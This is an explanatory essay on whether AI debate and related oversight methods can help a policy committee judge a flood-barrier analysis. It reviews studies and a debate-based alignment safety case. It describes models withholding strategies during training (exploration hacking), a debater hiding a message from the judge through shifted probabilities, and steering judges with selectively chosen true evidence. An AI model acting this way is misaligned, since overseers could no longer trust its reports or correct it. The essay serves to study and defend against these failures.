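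### Asking the advisers to resolve their disagreement

A committee can ask two models to work out why they disagree, rather than have them defend fixed positions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this method. Two models first answer a question independently. If their answers differ, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, meaning the premise, step or smaller question on which the dispute depends. Each then decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. They continue for up to five turns, until they agree or have narrowed the dispute to something the judge can check.

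For the flood barrier, one adviser would start from benefits of 500 million and the other from 350 million. They would trace the whole difference to the two lines for repair bills, and then to whether those lines cover the same bills. The committee could settle that by reading how the two lines are defined.

Jiang and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one model in the pair got right at first. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

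| Source of the final answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the question | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Judge after two separate cases, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better of the two models, alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and question set. But one of the two proposed answers was always right, so a coin toss between them would have scored 50%. By that standard, the debates gave these judges no useful help in choosing an answer, so debate was an easy method to beat. Disagreement resolution was better than a coin toss, but no better than taking the stronger model's answer. A committee may not know in advance which model is stronger, although a test with planted errors could give it some idea.

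The judges also contributed very little. The models reached agreement in about 98% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers. Its overall accuracy implies that more than a third of those answers were wrong, even though one of the models had started with the right one. Jiang and colleagues call these cases agreement traps. Only about a dozen disputes remained unresolved, so the experiment hardly tests whether a weak judge can decide a crux once the models have isolated it.

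Disagreement resolution's average gain over debate was 21.3 points for GLM and Kimi but only 4.3 for GPT-4o and Claude. In a further comparison using GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution did better than debate with the weakest judges and slightly worse with stronger ones. The method assumes that both models are honestly looking for the answer, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat it as easily as debate. They did not train any models with it.

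A committee could keep the useful part of this method by asking for the crux of the disagreement and checking it, even when the advisers say they now agree. If the adviser that started from 350 million concedes, the members should still ask which lines accounted for the difference and read the two definitions.

### Forecasts and questions of value

All of these measures work best when someone can establish the right answer. Zubeldia and colleagues left questions of significance and interpretive judgement out of their test because these generally have no clear ground truth. Zhang and colleagues exclude statements with no definite truth value from their model.

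The committee has to vote long before anyone can know how often the river will flood in 2060. Its staff could plant a wrong rainfall figure in the forecast and see whether the critic notices, but this wouldn't measure how well the critic judges whether past rainfall is a good guide to a warmer climate. They could also test the critic on old forecasts whose outcomes are now known, but it may have learned those outcomes in training. The committee has no reliable values of c and f to put into Bayes' rule for this forecast, so any percentage it calculated would depend on its own guess about the critic.

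Waiting will not settle how much weight a home should have compared with a warehouse, but the advisers can show how the decision depends on that weight. Suppose that 200 million of the 350 million in true benefits comes from protecting homes and 150 million from protecting businesses. The barrier is then worth its cost of 400 million only if the committee gives losses to homes at least 1.25 times the weight of losses to businesses. The members can check this arithmetic for errors. Whether 1.25 is too much is for the committee to decide, and no test with planted errors can measure how well a critic answers that question.

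## Whether debate-trained advisers would keep the guarantee in office

If the committee could buy a debate-trained model and have two copies of it argue about the flood barrier in front of the members, it would have the kind of debaters that the theory requires. However, the theory's guarantee might not apply to their debate.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points to part of the reason. The 2018 theorem is about certifying an answer, meaning that ideal debaters can show a limited judge which answer is right. Teaching a model to find right answers is a separate problem, and so is checking that a finished model finds them. The official has to do that checking, usually without having seen any of the training.

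### Two views of use after training

Under the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, the committee can ask the trained model for its answer without holding a debate, which leaves the members with no argument to judge. They have to rely on the developer's account of the training, including who judged the debates, what the questions were and whether lying had stopped winning debates by the end. A patient relies in much the same way on the exams a doctor has passed.

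In the 2023 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debates continue without a human judge while the model is in use. The committee only has to check whether Bob objected, but this means it relies heavily on his silence. If he objects, the members have to settle the point themselves or do without Alice's answer.

In one example from the 2023 paper, a model drafts a law, which is close to an official's work. A single character in a law can matter, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

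Neither view requires an official to read the exchange and pick a winner. A committee that does so acts as the judge did in training, except that its verdict no longer corrects the debaters. In both mathematics experiments, debate training improved the answers without making the criticism reliably honest. On present evidence, a committee with a debate-trained model would do better to ask it a question directly than to be persuaded by its debates.

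### The safety case, step by step

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Marie Buhl and three colleagues published in 2025, is the most detailed attempt to show how debate training could lead to safe use. They imagine a slightly superhuman model doing AI research inside the company that built it. One copy works in an offline data centre and sends out its results as research papers. Another copy, the "oracle", answers the developers' questions and can't run code.

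The oracle is the closer match to a policy adviser, but the sketch mostly covers the research copy. Buhl and colleagues note that the oracle needs its own argument to address misleading advice, persuasion and overreliance. Their case for the research copy has four steps.

First, the model must have learned to play the debate game well, meaning that training has settled at a point where neither debater could do much better with a different strategy. One danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, Bob might never use a strong counterargument that he doesn't want people to know about. To test Alice, a developer could freeze her and continue training Bob. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas but don't know how to get a robust guarantee.

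Second, playing well implies being honest, which the sketch defines as giving correct answers. Nobody can check this directly on questions too hard for people. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare the debate with an imaginary procedure that follows up every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule on each line. They need to show that this procedure is nearly always right and that a real debate gives nearly the same results. It could go wrong if the judges share a bias, or if a debater changes the meaning of a term from one part of an argument to another. In the flood-barrier analysis, "avoided repair bills" could mean householders' losses in one claim and insurers' payments in the next. Each claim would pass on its own, and the prover-estimator protocol, which the sketch is based on, doesn't penalise the inconsistency.

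Third, the model stays honest while in use. A model might behave well only during training, or might get questions unlike those it trained on. The proposed remedy is to keep training it for as long as it is in use. The developer uses debates to evaluate every answer the model gives and updates the weights at regular intervals, so lying continues to lower the model's reward. A staged debate doesn't change the weights, so the committee's advisers lack this protection unless the developer provides it separately.

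Fourth, the system is used where its remaining errors can be tolerated. As a precaution, Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much harm as it could, and ask how many bad actions it would take to cause a disaster. Suppose the research copy takes 2,000 actions with an error rate of 0.5%, and ruining a research project would take 40 coordinated bad actions. The copy would probably make about ten errors, so the project is probably safe.

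An official could check some of these steps better than others.

| Step | Who could check it | What to look at |
|---|---|---|
| The model plays well | The developer, or an outside evaluator with access to the training | Whether further training of Bob lowers Alice's reward |
| Playing well means being right | The official, in part | Test questions with known answers, judged by the official's own staff |
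| The model stays honest in use | The official, in part | Whether training continues, and whether repeated tests give the same results |
| The use tolerates errors | The official | Whether the decision can be reversed, delayed or taken in stages |

The official is therefore best placed to check the fourth step, which depends on the decision rather than the model. The first step needs records that only the developer has. A criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) is relevant to the third. Alignment safety cases mostly justify a finished system at release, whereas engineers in industries with a long history of safety cases use them to manage hazards throughout a system's life. A ministry that accepted an alignment safety case would need to know what would cause the developer to revise it later.

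Buhl and colleagues describe their argument as "not strong with current techniques". They also say that the third and fourth steps fail when a few errors can do great harm.

### One decision that cannot absorb an error

The sketch depends on defining low stakes to mean that the most damage a single decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If each decision can do at most 10,000 of damage and the developer retrains after every 20 decisions, a newly dishonest model can do at most 200,000 of damage before training starts to correct it.

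The barrier costs 400 million and brings benefits of 350 million, so a wrong answer would lose 50 million in one decision. Retraining afterwards would not recover the money. A disaster now takes one bad action instead of 40, so the fourth step no longer works. A low average error rate is little reassurance either, because a model that is wrong on 0.5% of all questions could be wrong far more often on large public projects, if those are the questions its judges got wrong.

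For high-stakes uses, Buhl and colleagues suggest holding debates over many candidate actions before the system takes any of them. A committee could similarly ask for a recommendation that has survived several debates. If a bad recommendation has a 30% chance of surviving one debate, it has about a 0.2% chance of surviving five independent debates. But if it survives because Bob can't see the flaw, it will probably survive all five. Building the barrier in stages, with a review after the first stage, might protect the committee more than extra debates, because the committee could then use new evidence to correct the mistake.

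### A different judge

In the DeepMind experiment on debate training, one small model with frozen weights judged every debate, so part of what the debaters learned was how to persuade that particular model. An official might see through tricks that worked on the model and fall for others that would not have worked on it.

Using people as judges in training wouldn't remove this problem entirely. Irving and colleagues expected human time to be too expensive for every debate, so they proposed training a model to predict people's verdicts and having it judge most debates. They also suggested showing the same debate to the model and a person to see how closely they agree. An official could ask a developer for the results of this comparison, preferably with judges similar to the officials who will take the advice.

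*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that human and model judges can respond very differently to debate, since reading the same debates helped people but not most of the model judges. A model judge's record in training is therefore weak evidence of how an official will respond. The debaters in that study were general-purpose models, and nobody seems to have published a test of debate-trained models with human judges.

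### A different subject

Kenton and colleagues trained their model on mathematics but see the greatest need for debate in tasks such as summarising long documents, open-ended research and weighing conflicting values. The safety case excludes questions that involve value judgements, partly because Buhl and colleagues expect people to be less biased when judging other questions. Deciding how much weight to give homes compared with warehouses is therefore one of the uses Kenton and colleagues hope for, but the only detailed argument that such a model would be safe does not cover it.

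Irving and colleagues, who originally proposed debate in 2018, had similar doubts. They accepted that someone could believe debate works for telling a cat from a dog but doubt that it works for complex moral questions, because people may not give up mistaken moral views. They also wrote that debate is "not designed as a solution to robustness issues", meaning failures on inputs unlike those in training, and they expected developers to need other methods for those. So they didn't promise that honesty learned on one subject would carry over to another.

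The gap is narrower for some parts of policy work. Finding the double count is much like finding a wrong step in a proof, and a developer could train debaters on old cost-benefit analyses with planted errors. This would not work for the forecast of flooding in 2060, because no one yet knows the correct answer.

### True evidence chosen to steer the judge

Debate training rewards winning, and the easiest way to win may be to manipulate the judge. If a developer used word limits to prevent judge hacking, as in the DeepMind experiment, the committee could impose the same limits on its advisers, since a critic trained to be brief may behave differently without them. Irving and colleagues expected that even ideal debaters would try to influence the judge's prior beliefs. They thought this would help if debaters can reduce a judge's biases more easily than they can strengthen them, and do harm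 otherwise.

An adviser can also steer a committee without saying anything false or causing a wrong verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater proves that it is, but picks evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms a belief about who is to blame, which nobody has debated.

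The same could happen with the flood barrier. An adviser could present the double count as a slip in one table, or as the latest of several slips by the same department. If both descriptions are true, the committee rejects the barrier either way. But the second description may also make it distrust the department's next proposal, which could be a good one.

Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for the 2023 protocol. In each round, Alice reports the probability that the next step of a long computation is 1 rather than 0, and a random number then decides the result. Bob can dispute a report that looks wrong. To send a hidden message, Alice shifts all her reports slightly up for "yes" or slightly down for "no". If the shift Δ is small enough, her chance of winning hardly changes. Over T rounds, the leaked information grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the whole message has leaked.

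This channel is less alarming in a short debate. The theorem protects Alice's chance of winning only for shifts below 1/(16d), where d is at least 150, so she can shift a probability of 50% by no more than about 0.04 percentage points without losing that protection. With shifts that small, a reader would need nearly six million rounds to guess the message correctly 98% of the time. The choice of evidence in ordinary language is a greater risk to the committee, because one well-chosen example could do as much. The theorem doesn't cover that case, and the paper reports no experiment with language models.

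As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to a steady drift over many rounds, even when no single report is far enough off to dispute. With a window of 256 rounds, he can catch shifts as small as the limit in the theorem. When Alice's claim is true, she still wins at least 60% of the time if she reports honestly, and at most one time in 150 if she keeps shifting her reports. This remedy requires the judge to do more checking.

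A committee could borrow the idea by asking each adviser whether the other's evidence, taken as a whole, favours a conclusion that nobody has argued for. Asking only whether any statement is false would not reveal this. Buhl and colleagues recognise the same weakness in their final check on research papers, which might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading.

### What the committee can verify from one adviser

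If the committee follows the 2018 view and just asks its model, it gets one answer with no opponent to challenge it. Zhang and colleagues work out when a person can safely accept a claim in this situation. Their protection against false claims holds whatever strategy the model uses, so it doesn't depend on the model's training.

The reviewer starts with an evidence score of 1. If a false claim has a probability of at most p of passing each check, each pass multiplies the score by 1/p. If the claim fails any check, the reviewer rejects it. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, the reviewer accepts a claim only once its score reaches 20. If each check catches half of all false claims, five passes are enough, because they bring the score to 2⁵, or 32.

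Weak checks take much longer. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reviewer who checks one of a conference schedule's 100 requirements at random on each pass, and gets 90% of checks right, needs more than 300 passes, which is more work than checking all 100 requirements once. If any mistake could cause a rejection, the reviewer could make only about one mistake in 3,000 checks and still be 90% sure of accepting a sound schedule.

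The method therefore suits claims with a short check that exposes most errors. For example, if someone multiplies two large tables of numbers, a quick randomised test catches a wrong product at least half the time. Under assumed rates of human error, a person who runs this test five times has at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong product, while a person who redoes the whole multiplication by hand has a higher chance. Few claims in a policy debate have a test like this.

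Questioning the model without such checks gives much less protection. Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. On a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers unchanged, and 15% of its wrong ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. No people took part, so these rates don't carry over to officials. But the reversal suggests that a reviewer who can tell good answers from bad on some questions may be unable to on harder ones, and may not notice.

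### Whether an imperfectly trained critic is still better

A defender of debate training can reply that a guarantee is the wrong standard, because general-purpose advisers have none either. Their developers also trained them with other judges and mostly on other subjects, and their mistakes do just as much harm in a single decision. The committee has to choose between two imperfect critics, and only the debate-trained one has practised finding flaws in an opponent's work.

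The training experiments partly support this reply, but critics also learned to attack correct solutions. Practice may therefore produce a critic that catches more real flaws but also raises more false objections.

Which critic is better therefore depends on the committee. Suppose 300 of 1,000 analyses have a serious flaw. A general-purpose critic catches 60% of the flaws and wrongly objects to 20% of the sound analyses, while a debate-trained critic catches 80% and wrongly objects to 50%. The committee upholds 90% of valid objections.

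| | General-purpose critic | Debate-trained critic |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed analyses accepted | 138 | 84 |
| Wrong decisions if members uphold 10% of false objections | 152 | 119 |
| Wrong decisions if members uphold 40% of false objections | 194 | 224 |

With these invented rates, the debate-trained critic is better as long as the members uphold fewer than about a quarter of the false objections. A committee whose staff can look up the disputed lines might stay below that threshold on a cost-benefit table, but would find it harder on a flood forecast. No developer has published such rates for a debate-trained critic on policy documents. A test with planted errors could measure them, along with how often the members uphold a false objection.
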